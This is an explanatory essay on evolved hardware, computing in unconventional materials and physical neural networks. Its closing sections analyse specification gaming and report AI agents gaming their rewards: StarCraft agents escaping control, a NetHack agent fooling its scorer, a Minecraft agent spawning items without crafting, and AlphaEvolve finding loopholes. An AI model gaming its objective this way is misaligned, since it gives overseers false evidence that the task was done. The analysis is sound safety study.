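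One task was to recognise handwritten digits that the group had reduced to 32 bits each. Before evolution, a conventional classifier trained on the network's outputs got about 31 per cent right. After 10,000 generations, the network reached almost 60 per cent with or without the classifier. A conventional neural network can reach about 87 per cent on the same reduced images. The evolved circuit's advantage was its speed of more than three million images per second.

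A second experiment is more directly relevant to Thompson's. The network received a stream of bits and had to repeat each one three steps later. It reached 100 per cent accuracy in under 250 generations, although it had no clocked memory to hold the bits. The researchers attribute its memory to capacitance and propagation delays in the chip.

Each bit lasted 0.16 microseconds, so the network remembered it for about half a microsecond. In further tests, networks remembered bits almost perfectly for seven or eight steps, or up to 1.3 microseconds. A signal that takes a few nanoseconds to pass each gate can circulate for that long in a network of 100 tables. These results confirm that unclocked gates can store information briefly, but they don't explain how the tone discriminator could tell 50 microseconds from 500.

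Norman-Tenazas and colleagues noticed that the same input did not produce exactly the same signals each time, which they attributed to electronic noise. They did not report moving a configuration to a second chip or changing the temperature.

### Heat, cold and other chips

The best modern evidence on portability comes from the 2021 pulse oscillator. When Whitley and colleagues loaded it onto three other chips of the same model, two gave no measurable output. The third oscillated at about 30 ± 5 kilohertz, roughly thirty times the target frequency. By comparison, Layzell's oscillators changed frequency by at most 30 per cent when he replaced their transistors.

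Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, and then the output fell to 0 volts. Normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. After the group chilled it to 7 °C, the chip produced no output for several minutes, then began to oscillate as it approached its usual operating temperature.

These failures are much worse than those of the tone discriminator, which still gave mostly correct outputs at 23.5 and 43.0 °C. But the oscillator was tested at harsher temperatures, 7 and 62 °C, and was unsteady even on its own chip. Whitley and colleagues also transferred only their best string. In 1996, a close relative of the best string had worked almost perfectly in a new part of the chip, and the same might have happened here if they had tried one.

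Heat made both circuits run faster, so the direction of the change agrees with Thompson's measurements. A change of several orders of magnitude is far too large for gate delays to explain, but a leakage current could be responsible, as it may have been in the tone discriminator. A simpler possibility is that the output voltage shifted slightly, which could have added many shallower dips to a count that included only those crossing 2 volts. Oscilloscope traces at several temperatures between 20 and 62 °C would help to distinguish the two explanations.

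Evidence from a second chip family therefore supports the sensitivity to heat and to the individual chip, though it comes from one circuit with a different task. The Leipzig tone discriminator reproduces the main result of 1996, but no one appears to have reproduced the influence of unconnected cells. A researcher could look for it by tracing every path to the output of a working iCE40 circuit and then clamping the blocks that are not on any path. Whitley and colleagues mention that the seven unused logic elements in each block might help or hinder evolution, but they did not test this.

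### Software and chips for further work

*BitstreamEvolution*, the open-source software that grew out of the 2021 experiments, makes such work cheaper. It needs an iCE40 board, a small Arduino microcontroller and a Linux computer. One of its selection methods sorts circuits into a 50-by-50 grid by their lowest and highest output voltages, then breeds from the best circuit in each cell. This preserves circuits that behave differently from one another, whereas Thompson's population soon consisted of close relatives.

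The software can also start from a saved population, so a researcher could repeat Thompson's most encouraging test of portability, in which a population recovered within 100 generations of moving to new silicon. But the built-in fitness functions reward only pulse counts, variation in the output or a mixture of the two. Tone discrimination and scoring on several chips would need new code.

Whitley and colleagues found that they could not save time by splitting the tests among several FPGAs, because the chips differed and the candidates' scores would not be comparable. These differences could help make the evolved circuits more robust if the computer assigned each candidate to a random chip in every generation, much as Stoica's group had chosen at random between a chip and a simulator. This would take no more tests than a search on a single chip, though the scores would be noisier.

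Some later research avoids the problem by using FPGAs as ordinary digital machines. Whitley (*Neuroevolving Electronic Dynamical Networks*, 2024) put a simulated neural network of 628 neurons on a large Xilinx chip to score candidates faster. The chip updates the neurons' states with digital arithmetic, so the network should behave identically on any working chip of that model.

Suitable chips are easier to get than they were after the XC6200 disappeared, but the supply still depends on a few products. DigiKey's listing, *iCE40 HX FPGA iCE40HX1K iCE40™ HX FPGA Embedded Evaluation Board*, marks one board with the 2021 chip as "Not For New Designs". That status applies to the board, not the chip, and Lattice has sold its own boards. Fritzsch and colleagues identify the Anlogic Eagle family as a promising candidate for their file-shortening methods, because its format is also reasonably well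 documented. Moving an evolved circuit to an Eagle chip would still require a new mapping of the cells, and probably a new search.

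## Using unmodelled material physics on purpose

A new family of FPGAs gives a search different gates and wires, but engineers still design them to behave digitally. Julian Miller, who had evolved circuits from messy simulated gates, thought a search might do better with a material nobody had made predictable. Evolved circuits had already exploited the physics of silicon chips, so in *Evolution in materio* (2002) he and Keith Downing suggested evolving computation directly in other materials, especially ones that engineers do not normally use for electronics.

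Harding and Miller (2004) argued for moving away from standard components because manufacturers make them respond predictably, which may be the wrong property for a search that works by finding unexpected behaviour. Miller and Downing wanted to give the search more unmodelled physics to use, whereas Thompson and Layzell had made a circuit robust by steering the search away from it.

### A block of matter in place of a chip

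The procedure resembles intrinsic evolution on an FPGA. A computer applies a set of configuration voltages to electrodes on the material, which changes how the material conducts or stores charge. It then sends in an input signal, measures the output at another electrode and calculates a score. A genetic algorithm uses the scores to choose the next voltages. In a third paper, *Evolution in Materio*, Harding, Miller and Rietman compare the voltages to a computer program, because changing them makes the same material do a different job.

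Each configuration bit of an FPGA sets a particular switch. In a material sample, a configuration voltage can affect the whole sample, and its effect may depend on all the other voltages, so an engineer would struggle to plan such a device.

Harding and colleagues argue that a material is a better model of itself than any simulation, and that any solution the search finds can be built because it already exists. Both points also applied to Thompson's FPGA, as did the drawback of poor portability.

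### Two tones in a liquid-crystal display

Harding and Miller began with liquid crystal, the material in flat displays. Its molecules can move about like those of a liquid but tend to point the same way, and an electric field can turn them. A layer of liquid crystal between two electrodes acts roughly like a leaky capacitor.

They removed an ordinary display from its controller and laid it on a version of Layzell's evolvable motherboard with 64 contact pads. The display had over 200 contacts, so many pads touched more than one. Switches could connect each pad to one of eight lines or leave it unconnected. One line carried the input tone, one led to the recorder, one was grounded, and the other five held constant voltages between −10 and +10 volts. Each candidate was a list of 64 connections and five voltages.

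The task was a version of Thompson's tone discrimination, with tones of 100 hertz and 5 kilohertz in quarter-second bursts. The output had to stay below 0.1 volts for the low tone and above it for the high one, and the score was the fraction of readings on the correct side. The printed formula reverses the two cases, but the text and the recorded response agree on the version given here. The population had 40 members and evolved by mutation alone, because recombination would often have produced illegal wirings, such as ones with two outputs. A run of 100 generations took about 100 minutes, compared with two to three weeks for Thompson's experiment.

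Some runs failed. In the best result, the output was mostly high for the high tone and mostly low for the low one, but unsteady. Harding, Miller and Rietman report in a position paper that the task was easier in liquid crystal than in an FPGA. The comparison is not quite fair, because their tones differed in frequency by a factor of 50 and Thompson's by a factor of ten. Thompson's final circuit also gave a clean output.

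The material may also have needed only simple physics to do the task. At a given voltage, a capacitor passes 50 times as much current at 5 kilohertz as at 100 hertz, so a capacitor between the input and the recorder could be enough to raise the output for the high tone. Harding and colleagues suspected a similar mechanism, a network of resistance and capacitance inside the display.

They thought the switches were an unlikely cause because their capacitance was only about 20 picofarads. With the board's 4,700-ohm protective resistors, that gives a charging time of about 0.1 microseconds, a thousandth of the time the faster tone spends at each voltage. But they acknowledged that they had not proved the liquid crystal was responsible. Replacing the display with a few ordinary capacitors would have been a useful control.

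Results were harder to reproduce than in 1996. When Harding and colleagues reloaded a successful configuration into the same display, it no longer worked. Evolving the population for another two or three generations restored the behaviour. The researchers could not tell whether the liquid crystal or another component was unstable. Layzell's oscillators had also depended on what happened before a test, and liquid crystal has more ways to retain traces of earlier voltages because its molecules can turn.

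The York group later evolved a controller that steered a simulated robot around obstacles. It also evolved logic gates, but these were slow and sometimes stopped working. The group concluded that liquid crystal was a poor material for conventional logic and better suited to other kinds of computing. Gordon Pask's electrochemical ear of the 1950s was an earlier attempt at such computing.

### Logic gates in clusters of gold particles

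Other groups tried solid materials. The trade magazine New Electronics describes work at Durham University in 2014 with carbon nanotubes scattered through an insulating polymer. The applied voltages did not move the nanotubes, so training found conducting paths that were already there and used them for simple logic, such as adding two bits.

*Evolution of a designless nanoparticle network into reconfigurable Boolean logic* (2015), by Bose, Lawrence and colleagues at the University of Twente, reported the best-known result a year later. The device was a disordered cluster of up to 100 gold particles, each 20 nanometres across, separated by insulating molecules. Two electrodes carried the inputs, one carried the output, and six held constant control voltages. The genetic algorithm changed only these six voltages.

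Each particle acts as a single-electron transistor. Adding an electron to such a small piece of metal takes a noticeable amount of energy, so current flows through the particle only at certain voltages. This makes the response highly nonlinear, which is necessary for logic. An XOR gate, for example, must give a high output when only one input is high but a low output when both are, and a network that only added its inputs could not do that.

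The cluster of gold nanoparticles could be configured as any two-input logic gate. The University of Twente's *Darwin on a Chip* lists 16 gates, and Physics Today's *Clump of gold nanoparticles acts as energy-efficient logic gates* (2015) mentions six basic gates and a two-bit adder. The counts are compatible because the 16 include trivial functions such as a constant 0. According to Phys.org's *Researchers use disordered matter for computation, evolving breakthrough nanoparticle Boolean logic network* (2015), the search nearly always succeeded within 200 generations. That took about an hour, mostly because the input signals were slow.

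The experiment ran at about 0.3 kelvin. In a warmer cluster, heat gives electrons enough energy to hop onto particles regardless of the control voltages, and the uneven response disappears. Wilfred van der Wiel, who led the work with Hajo Broersma, told New Atlas that 20-nanometre particles have to stay below about 5 kelvin, and that smaller ones could in principle work at room temperature.

He also said that the group understood the general physics but did not know which paths the current took. Thompson and Layzell, by contrast, never identified the effect that timed the pulses. Mensing, van der Wiel and Heuer (2023), in *A kinetic Monte Carlo Approach for Boolean Logic Functionality*, simulated gold networks using the established theory of single electrons, and the simulated networks could also act as logic gates. But nobody can model in advance how the particles in a particular cluster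 are arranged.

The Twente group presented evolution as a way to handle differences between devices, because the search can find suitable voltages for each cluster. The method is portable, but the voltages it finds are not, so every cluster needs its own hour of evolution.

### From breeding voltages to calculating them

In the group's later silicon devices, charge hops through a random network of boron atoms implanted in a tiny region between eight electrodes. Researchers first called these devices dopant network processing units and now call them reconfigurable nonlinear-processing units. They first set the control voltages with a genetic algorithm on the chip, as with the gold clusters. *Dopant Network Processing Units* (2020) describes how they switched to a faster method, in which they measure the output current for many combinations of voltages and fit a software neural network to the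 measurements. This surrogate model predicts the current without explaining it, and a computer can use it to calculate how to adjust every voltage at once.

Like extrinsic evolution, training on a surrogate evaluates candidates in software, but the surrogate models one particular device, including its quirks. *Space-Charge-Driven Nonlinear Charge Transport in Silicon Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units* (2026) attributes the devices' nonlinear response to the build-up of charge inside the silicon. Early versions ran at 77 kelvin, but leaving out an acid-cleaning step during manufacture produced devices that work at room temperature.

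These devices belong to a wider class called physical neural networks, in which electronic, optical or magnetic hardware does part of the calculation that software does in an ordinary neural network. Twente's most advanced demonstration is of speech recognition, reported in *In-materia speech recognition* (Zolfagharinejad, Büchel and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). The team fed recorded words through one silicon device 64 times, each time with a different random set of control voltages. The 64 outputs went to a neural network on an IBM chip that stores the network's weights in the resistance of memory cells.

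The hardware recognised 96.2 per cent of spoken digits, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points over ten repeated measurements. With the second stage in software, accuracy on the digits was 98.5 per cent. The hardware scored 89.3 per cent on a harder set of spoken commands.

The device's short memory came from a stray capacitance of 10 to 100 picofarads at its output, which charged through the silicon over about a millisecond. Thompson and Layzell had suspected similar slow charging in the tone discriminator. In the Twente device, the charging was part of the design and the researchers could measure it.

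### Measuring the device during training

A surrogate is only as good as its match to the hardware, so some researchers take measurements on the device while they train it. One way is to nudge all the settings at once and watch the error, as in *Multiplexed gradient descent* (2023). For small nudges δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the error changes by about

ΔC ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_Nδ_N

where gᵢ is the gradient for setting i, meaning the change in error per unit change in that setting. If the nudges are independent and average to zero, multiplying ΔC by δᵢ and averaging over many trials cancels the other terms:

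gᵢ ≈ average(ΔC × δᵢ) / average(δᵢ²)

The computer then moves each setting a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Here is an invented example with two control voltages.

| Nudge to voltage 1 | Nudge to voltage 2 | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| +0.01 V | +0.01 V | +0.01 |
| +0.01 V | −0.01 V | +0.03 |
| −0.01 V | +0.01 V | −0.03 |
| −0.01 V | −0.01 V | −0.01 |

When voltage 1 goes up, the error rises by 0.02 on average, so g₁ is 2 per volt. When voltage 2 goes up, the error falls by 0.01 on average, so g₂ is −1 per volt. The computer should therefore lower voltage 1 and raise voltage 2. Like a genetic algorithm, this method needs no model of the device, but it also estimates which way to move each setting.

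Nudging many settings at once saves a great deal of time. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) applies a method of this type to a light-based network with 1,796 settings. Testing each setting separately would take 3,592 passes through the network for every step, whereas nudging them all at random gives a rough estimate in two passes. After at most 500 steps, accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 83.54 to 94.49 per cent.

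That experiment used a simulated chip, and the simulated manufacturing flaws and heat effects had reduced performance by only 1.42 points, so most of the improvement must have come from further training or from correcting other differences between the original software model and the simulated chip. *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in nanophotonic neural networks* (2022) reports gradients measured by a different method on a real optical chip. The measurements became less accurate as the settings approached their best values, probably because of light loss and heat spreading between components. Measuring the real device removes the need for an accurate model, but the last improvements are still hard to make.

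### Old settings on the same device and on new ones

Of the two weaknesses that Thompson found in 1996, researchers have made more progress with drift than with transfer to other silicon.

Escudero, Zolfagharinejad and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Analogue Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks based on Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units*, trained networks on surrogates and then ran some of them on a real silicon device, which stood in for each unit in turn. The device did not quite match its surrogate, partly because of temperature and ageing, so they kept the control voltages and refitted only the final gains, which scale the device's outputs before the network adds them up. The hardware then separated two interlocking crescents of points with 100 per cent accuracy and two one-turn spirals with 98.4 per cent.

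This is a clear advance on the liquid crystal, whose saved configurations were useless until the search was run again. But Escudero and colleagues give no rate of drift, so it is unclear how often a working product would need the correction. *Wireless Physical Neural Networks (WPNNs)* (2026) still lists calibration drift and differences between devices among the obstacles to reproducible results.

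Moving to a second silicon device is harder. Zolfagharinejad and colleagues write that the network that interprets a device's output must be trained to match it, because "every DNPU is unique." They accept that being unable to copy settings is a disadvantage but suggest it could help where security matters, presumably because stolen settings would be of little use on another device.

Even the best choice of electrodes varies. In *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection*, van den Belt, Escudero and colleagues (2026) let training decide which electrodes should carry the inputs and which the control voltages. They repeated this 250 times for each of two tasks on surrogates of two devices. Of the 210 possible arrangements, training favoured different ones for different devices and for different tasks.

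Separate training largely made up for the differences. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, networks based on the two surrogates reached 68.0 and 68.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.8 and 64.1 per cent when the electrodes were chosen at random. The similar scores show that the training method works on both models, but not that settings from one device would work on the other.

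Results are more encouraging for optical chips, because engineers design their layout and manufacturing alters it only slightly. *LCAP* (2026) reports the accuracy of a trained optical network on 30 chips not used in its training.

| Treatment of the new chips | Average accuracy | Worst chip |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings, unchanged | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| One correction shared by all chips | 92.7% | 89.2% |
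| Shared correction plus 32 test signals per chip | 93.4% | 90.5% |

About 95 per cent of the recovered accuracy came from the shared correction. Most of the original loss therefore came from differences between the ideal model and chips in general, which one correction could fix. If the same holds for chips from different production batches, a manufacturer would need to test each one only briefly. A shared correction would probably help a disordered silicon device less, because the device's useful behaviour comes from the random positions of its atoms.

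Another approach, used in reservoir computing, is close to Thompson's proposal to test on about ten chips. In reservoir computing, researchers leave the material untrained and train only a readout, a set of weights that combines the material's outputs. *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework* (2026) assigns different stretches of the training signal to different devices, so that a single readout learns from all of them. The readout can work on a new device without further training if that device's variation falls within the range covered by the training devices. Thompson and Layzell's four-chip rig had a similar limit.

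The problem found in 1996 is therefore smaller but not solved. On a single device, refitting a few gains can replace a new search. When devices get their behaviour from disorder, researchers have mostly accepted that they must train each one separately in order to use the material. Transfer works best where engineers have designed most of the device and can model it, but this gives up part of the benefit Miller and Downing hoped for.

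Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how long each device takes to train. Van der Wiel hopes to see the silicon devices in hearing aids, according to the University of Twente's *Material that listens*, and existing chip factories could plausibly make them. In Escudero and colleagues' set-up, the voltages take about 5 milliseconds to settle for each measurement. If a surrogate took a hypothetical 100,000 measurements, every hearing aid would need more than eight minutes of measurement before training began. The device itself responds in about 10 nanoseconds. Most of the delay comes from the laboratory instruments, so faster electronics could shorten it considerably.

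## When search exploits physics that the designer left out

Miller and Downing wanted searches to use physics that nobody had modelled. Thompson's group had predicted that a search on a real chip would do so anyway, and Layzell had excluded mains hum from his scores, but neither foresaw exactly which effects their circuits would rely on. Bird and Layzell concluded that unconstrained evolution on real hardware may exploit "any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour", and that such characteristics exist throughout the search's surroundings.

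This is because the search needs only a measured score, not a model of the device, as the Sussex group had argued in 1995. The score depends on everything that physically affects the circuit or the instruments during the test, so the search optimises over all of these influences, whether or not anyone has listed them. It does not favour the unlisted ones. Thompson and Layzell's four-chip circuit, for example, needed only a clock and ordinary logic with delays.

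### Four conditions for exploitation

Suppose that u is the strength of some physical effect during a test, such as a stray signal, and that k is how strongly the circuit's output responds to it. The configuration determines k. If a mutation changes k by a small amount Δk, the score changes by about

ΔS ≈ a × u × Δk

where a is the change in score per unit change in the output. A model that leaves out the effect predicts no change, but the measured score rises or falls anyway, and selection acts on the measured score.

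Real circuits are rarely this linear, but the formula shows four requirements for exploitation. The effect has to change the score, so neither a nor u can be zero. Some available mutation has to alter the circuit's response to the effect, or Δk will always be zero. The gain from a small step, ΔS, has to stand out from measurement noise, and later mutations have to be able to add to it. The effect also has to stay roughly constant from test to test. If u is as often negative as positive, a mutation that raises the score in one test lowers it in another, and the gains cancel.

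Both episodes met all four conditions. The last column gives a case in which each condition was missing.

| Condition | Tone discriminator | Radio receivers | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect changes the score | An unidentified change in the silicon affected the average output voltage | Outside signals earned points for amplitude and frequency | Mains hum earned no frequency points, because Layzell excluded 60 Hz and below |
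| Mutations can alter the response | Changing the source of an unused input changed the physical circuit | Switches could connect a track to a transistor | In a properly clocked circuit, transients die away before they can alter a stored bit |
| Small steps pay | The integrator registered slight differences in voltage | Even amplified noise scored something | Thompson's earlier searches, scored by the logic threshold, failed |
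| The effect stays constant | Every test used the same corner of one chip, at nearly the same temperature | Computers ran nearby, and their signals held steady for two milliseconds | The four-chip rig varied the silicon, temperature and supply |

The evidence is better for some entries than for others. Two neighbouring ancestors of the tone discriminator had identical logic diagrams but behaved differently, which is direct evidence that mutations could change how the circuit used unmodelled physics. Nobody measured how much the first of these steps raised the score. For constancy, the clearest evidence comes from Miller and Hartmann's simulated multipliers, which could exploit the errors of individual gates when those errors stayed fixed for a whole run.

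Evolution can exploit an effect that is present in only some tests. In the earlier worked example, a circuit that amplified an outside signal scored 2.95 and one that amplified noise scored 0.78. If the first circuit scored nothing whenever the signal was absent, it would still do better on average if the signal was present in more than 26 per cent of tests (0.78 / 2.95). Selection by rank would change that figure, but switching off the computers now and then would probably not have been enough to eliminate the receivers.

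The conditions do not guarantee exploitation either. Ten of Layzell's 20 runs produced real oscillators, although all 20 used the same scoring in the same laboratory. A real oscillator could score slightly higher than a receiver, and chance determined which kind of circuit a run found first.

### A circuit that worked and one that did not

The tone discriminator met Thompson's specification, and someone could have used it to tell the two tones apart. Its weakness was that it depended on that particular chip and a suitable room temperature.

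The receivers never did their task, even in the laboratory where they evolved, because they amplified an outside signal instead of generating their own as an oscillator does. They evolved because the score rewarded amplitude and frequency regardless of the signal's source, and because a signal that scored well reached them by a route the designers had not accounted for, either the air or possibly a cable.

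Correcting either fault might have prevented this. With the board shielded, a receiver would have had only noise to amplify, and in a longer test a signal whose frequency drifted would have lost most of its points for frequency.

Collections of similar cases usually separate the two kinds of fault. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* distinguishes misspecified fitness functions from software or hardware bugs that evolution exploits. Its sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), covers other kinds of machine learning and similarly separates flawed rewards from environments with too few constraints, but calls the boundary fuzzy.

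The category depends on the repair, as one example from Dharna and colleagues shows. Researchers trained software agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area in which they had control, and then the game's built-in player took over and fought well. Dharna and colleagues count this as a fault in the environment because the researchers fixed it by changing the boundary rule. They add that it would have counted as a flawed reward if the researchers had instead penalised agents for handing over control. The receivers would fit either category. The tone discriminator fits neither very well, since its score was correct for the conditions of the test.

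### Bird and Layzell's argument about new sensors

Bird and Layzell were more interested in the receivers as sensors than as failures. They called a sensor novel if it responds to something in the environment that the organism or device had not previously used. Their biological example is a bone that supported the gills in early fish, later propped up the jaw, and eventually became one of the small bones that carry sound through the mammalian ear. The bone already happened to transmit vibrations, and evolution modified it for hearing.

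They argued that a simulation cannot reproduce this process. To simulate a sensor, a programmer has to choose which stimuli to include, because simulating all of them would take too much computation, and write down how each one changes the sensor's state. Evolution can then choose among these stimuli or combine them in new ways, but it cannot discover any others.

In their view, a device can acquire a new sensor only if it operates in the physical world, its basic parts have no fixed roles, and those parts are sensitive to many kinds of stimulus. The evolvable motherboard met all three requirements. Its transistors did not have to stay within their normal operating ranges, and a copper track could serve as a wire in one circuit and an aerial in another. Such aerials can surprise engineers too. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) shows that attackers can send radio commands, at kilobits per second,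 to devices that contain no radio.

Using real hardware is not enough by itself. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) describes an experiment in which biologists investigated whether backbones evolved in early fish because a stiffer body swims better. They raced swimming robots towards a light in a tank and evolved the stiffness and length of the robots' tails. The real water provided complicated fluid dynamics that would have been hard to simulate. But every robot had one light sensor, and the genotype described only the tail, so no mutation could have produced a robot that sensed anything else. Winfield says the method can evolve a better backbone but cannot evolve the first one.

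Few people have followed up the idea. Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, reports that in most work on sensor evolution in robots, evolution only chooses the number, type and position of sensors from a designer's library. Braccini proposes giving a robot very broadband sensors, such as one that covers electric fields from 10 MHz to 26.5 GHz, and letting software learn which signals matter. The robot could then detect considerably more stimuli, but a designer would still decide which ones.

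### Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that had acquired its own sensors. Gordon Pask, a British builder of learning machines, described it at a symposium in November 1958. Bird and Di Paolo write in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* that Pask first made it work in 1956 or 1957, during a night of experiments with his friend Stafford Beer.

The device was a dish of ferrous sulphate solution with small platinum electrodes in it. When current flows, threads of metallic iron grow between the electrodes. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it carries more current and keeps growing, while a thread that carries no current dissolves. The power supply limits the total current, so the threads compete for it. Most side branches disappear, and a stable network can form.

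To train the network, Pask connected some of the electrodes to an output device and increased the current when the output did what he wanted. The extra current let the threads grow further, but Pask did not specify where. Because vibration, temperature, acidity and magnetic fields all affect how threads form, a network could become sensitive to any of them as it grew. After about half a day of training, one network could distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz tone. Pask also reported networks that responded to magnetism and to changes in acidity.

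Pask called the parts of such a machine building material, with no function defined in advance. *Glamour muscles* (2023), a paper on what it means for a machine to be embodied, quotes his contrasting example of a valve (the amplifying component used before the transistor), which is meant to accept only an electrical input. Like valves, Layzell's transistors were made for a defined function, but his search could use them as building material.

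The historical evidence for the ear is thin. Beer could not remember exactly how he and Pask had rewarded the network, and Bird and Di Paolo know of no independent replication. Beer did recall hanging a microphone out of the window to pick up traffic noise from Baker Street, but Bird and Di Paolo do not say how the sound reached the network. If the microphone fed a voltage to the electrodes, the microphone was the ear and the network only learned to respond to an electrical signal. If a loudspeaker played the sound beside the dish, the network itself must have sensed the vibrations.

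The evidence for Layzell's receivers is better on this point, because a hand held near the board changed their output. They certainly had an input that nobody had provided, although its usual source remains uncertain.

### Unforeseen effects in simulators

Programmers often don't know what their simulations contain, although Bird and Layzell's argument assumes that they do. In one example from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, made of simulated cells, to move across the ground. To save computing time, their program calculated the motion of small robots in longer time steps than for large ones.

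The robots evolved to have only a few cells. With such long time steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed them out again with an upward force. This gave the robots energy from nowhere, and they vibrated quickly across the surface.

A longer step can return more energy to the robot. As a rough illustration, a cell moving down at 1 metre per second can sink up to 0.1 millimetres in a step of 0.1 milliseconds, and up to 1 millimetre in a step of 1 millisecond. If the upward force grows in proportion to depth, as a spring's does, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so a step ten times as long can return 100 times as much energy. The robots could lengthen the step by losing cells, which meets the condition that mutations can alter the response.

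Evolution exploited the simulation's time step, which nobody had listed as part of the robots' environment, so an effect can be unforeseen in a simulation as well as on a chip. This refutes the strongest version of Bird and Layzell's claim, that a simulation contains only the interactions its programmer chose. It is not a counterexample to their conclusion, which concerns new senses, because the robots gained only a source of energy.

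Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, proposes a simulation that addresses the problem more directly. Its world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same simple rules. An organism's body, like its surroundings, is a pattern of activity in this grid. Evolution can use almost any process that the grid supports, so no programmer has to specify in advance what counts as a sensor. Such a system would meet the requirement that parts have no fixed roles, and perhaps also the requirement of sensitivity to many stimuli, if the rules were rich enough.

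Taylor's grid and a physical circuit still differ in what can affect them. Everything that can happen in the grid follows from its rules and starting state, even if nobody can foresee it. A circuit on a laboratory bench can also respond to things outside the apparatus, such as a soldering iron, a hand or a computer across the room. Bird and Layzell have good reason to say that simulating all this is practically impossible. Their claim that only physical systems can ever construct novel sensors holds only if unforeseen effects inside a program don't count as new stimuli.

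Simulated exploits are also easier to recognise. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), a search guided by a language model designed solar panels with very high scores, partly by leaving tiers of the structure floating in the air. The researchers repeatedly ran the search, checked the designs for violations of physical law, and patched the score or the simulator. That check would not have caught Layzell's receivers or Thompson's discriminator, because a circuit on a real device cannot violate physical law. An engineer has to find out how the circuit works and then decide whether the mechanism is acceptable.

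### How much overfitting explains

A sceptic could call all this ordinary overfitting. In machine learning, a model overfits when it relies on accidental features of its training data and so does badly on new data. The tone discriminator relied on accidental features of one corner of one chip and did worse elsewhere. Bird and Layzell make a similar comparison with organisms in unchanging environments, where specialists can thrive and nothing favours a more general solution.

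The comparison predicts that circuits will fail when conditions change, and that testing in varied conditions will help, as it did for Thompson and Layzell. The same remedy works in software. In another experiment from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, simulated animals had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some scored well while ignoring most of what they could sense. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so an animal could succeed by eating every second object. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

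Those animals exploited a pattern in inputs that the researchers had given them. Most descriptions of overfitting assume a fixed set of inputs like this. If a model calculates y = f(x), the experimenter knows what x contains, and overfitting means that the search has found a poor function f. Layzell's oscillators were supposed to have no signal input at all. The receivers acquired one, so their output was

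y = f(z)

where z was a signal that Layzell had not recorded and did not know was there. Collecting more data of the same kind would not have revealed z, because it was not in the data.

The usual check for overfitting, which is to test the finished model on data held back during training, might not have revealed it either. The equivalent for the receiver would be a fresh set of two-millisecond tests in the same laboratory, and it could have passed many of them as long as the computers were still on. A defender of the overfitting account could reply that held-back data should always come from the conditions in which people will use the model. That is good advice, but someone has to think of the conditions that matter.

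Overfitting also implies that a model does its task in training and fails elsewhere, but the receivers did not do the task anywhere. They had overfitted the two-millisecond window to the extent that a longer test would have revealed their unsteady output. If a nearby machine had constantly emitted a steady 25-kilohertz signal, however, a receiver would have passed a test of any length in that room without being an oscillator. The fault would have been in the definition of success, so no amount of testing against that definition would have exposed it.

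### From evolved circuits to AI systems

Dharna and colleagues use the receivers as evidence about AI, and most of the other anecdotes in their collection of 26 concern large language models or systems that learn by trial and error. They use the radio to show that a learning system in the real world can exploit anything that influences its objective, including "wiring, ambient signals, lab conditions, humans". They conclude that people should deploy learning systems in such settings with great care.

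Their account of the experiment is tidier than Bird and Layzell's, though the differences don't affect the lesson much. It describes one circuit with a nearly perfect score, where Bird and Layzell describe several with high scores. It also says that the researchers left out capacitors to force the search towards an unusual solution, but Bird and Layzell say they did so because large capacitors are hard to put on a chip.

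The basic inference is sound, because the argument from the formula does not depend on mutation or on circuits. Any procedure that strengthens whatever raised a measured score will strengthen any exploits it finds along with genuine solutions. The StarCraft agents learned by a different method from Layzell's circuits, but they too scored well by relying on something outside the intended system. The inputs and actions that a designer intended are therefore not a reliable guide to those a trained system will use.

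However, the four conditions apply less strictly to more capable systems. Blind evolution must reach a design through small changes, none of which lowers the score. A system with some knowledge of its task can make several changes at once. AlphaEvolve, for instance, is an evolutionary search in which a language model writes the mutations to a computer program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that a user saw it create a new type of list that defined length differently. Random edits would be very unlikely to produce this, since a half-finished version would probably crash. The developers had added a second AI system to look for common loopholes before each search began, but new ones still appeared often.

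The tone discriminator took thousands of generations to evolve, so the effect it used had to persist for weeks. An agent that can explore its surroundings during a single task needs a loophole to last only long enough to find and use it. Varying the conditions between tests worked well for Thompson and Layzell, but it may protect less well against such agents.

Better search can also reach effects that weaker methods miss. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for the dungeon game NetHack that had to find a character called the Oracle. It stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters look like other characters. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the scoring program accepted it, giving the agent a recorded success rate of 40 per cent. Earlier agents had not found this trick. The researchers suspected that theirs did because a language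 model's judgments of progress had helped it explore more of the game.

But prior knowledge can also steer a system away from an exploit. In a Minecraft experiment from the same collection, an agent pretrained on a wide range of human play learned to make items appear in its inventory without crafting them, which earned the reward but left it unable to make better tools. An agent pretrained only on the first few minutes of human games did not learn this exploit, and it reached the larger rewards that depended on real tools. The researchers thought this was because it had a stronger habit of crafting items properly. Layzell's search started from random circuits, so it had no such prior knowledge to build on.

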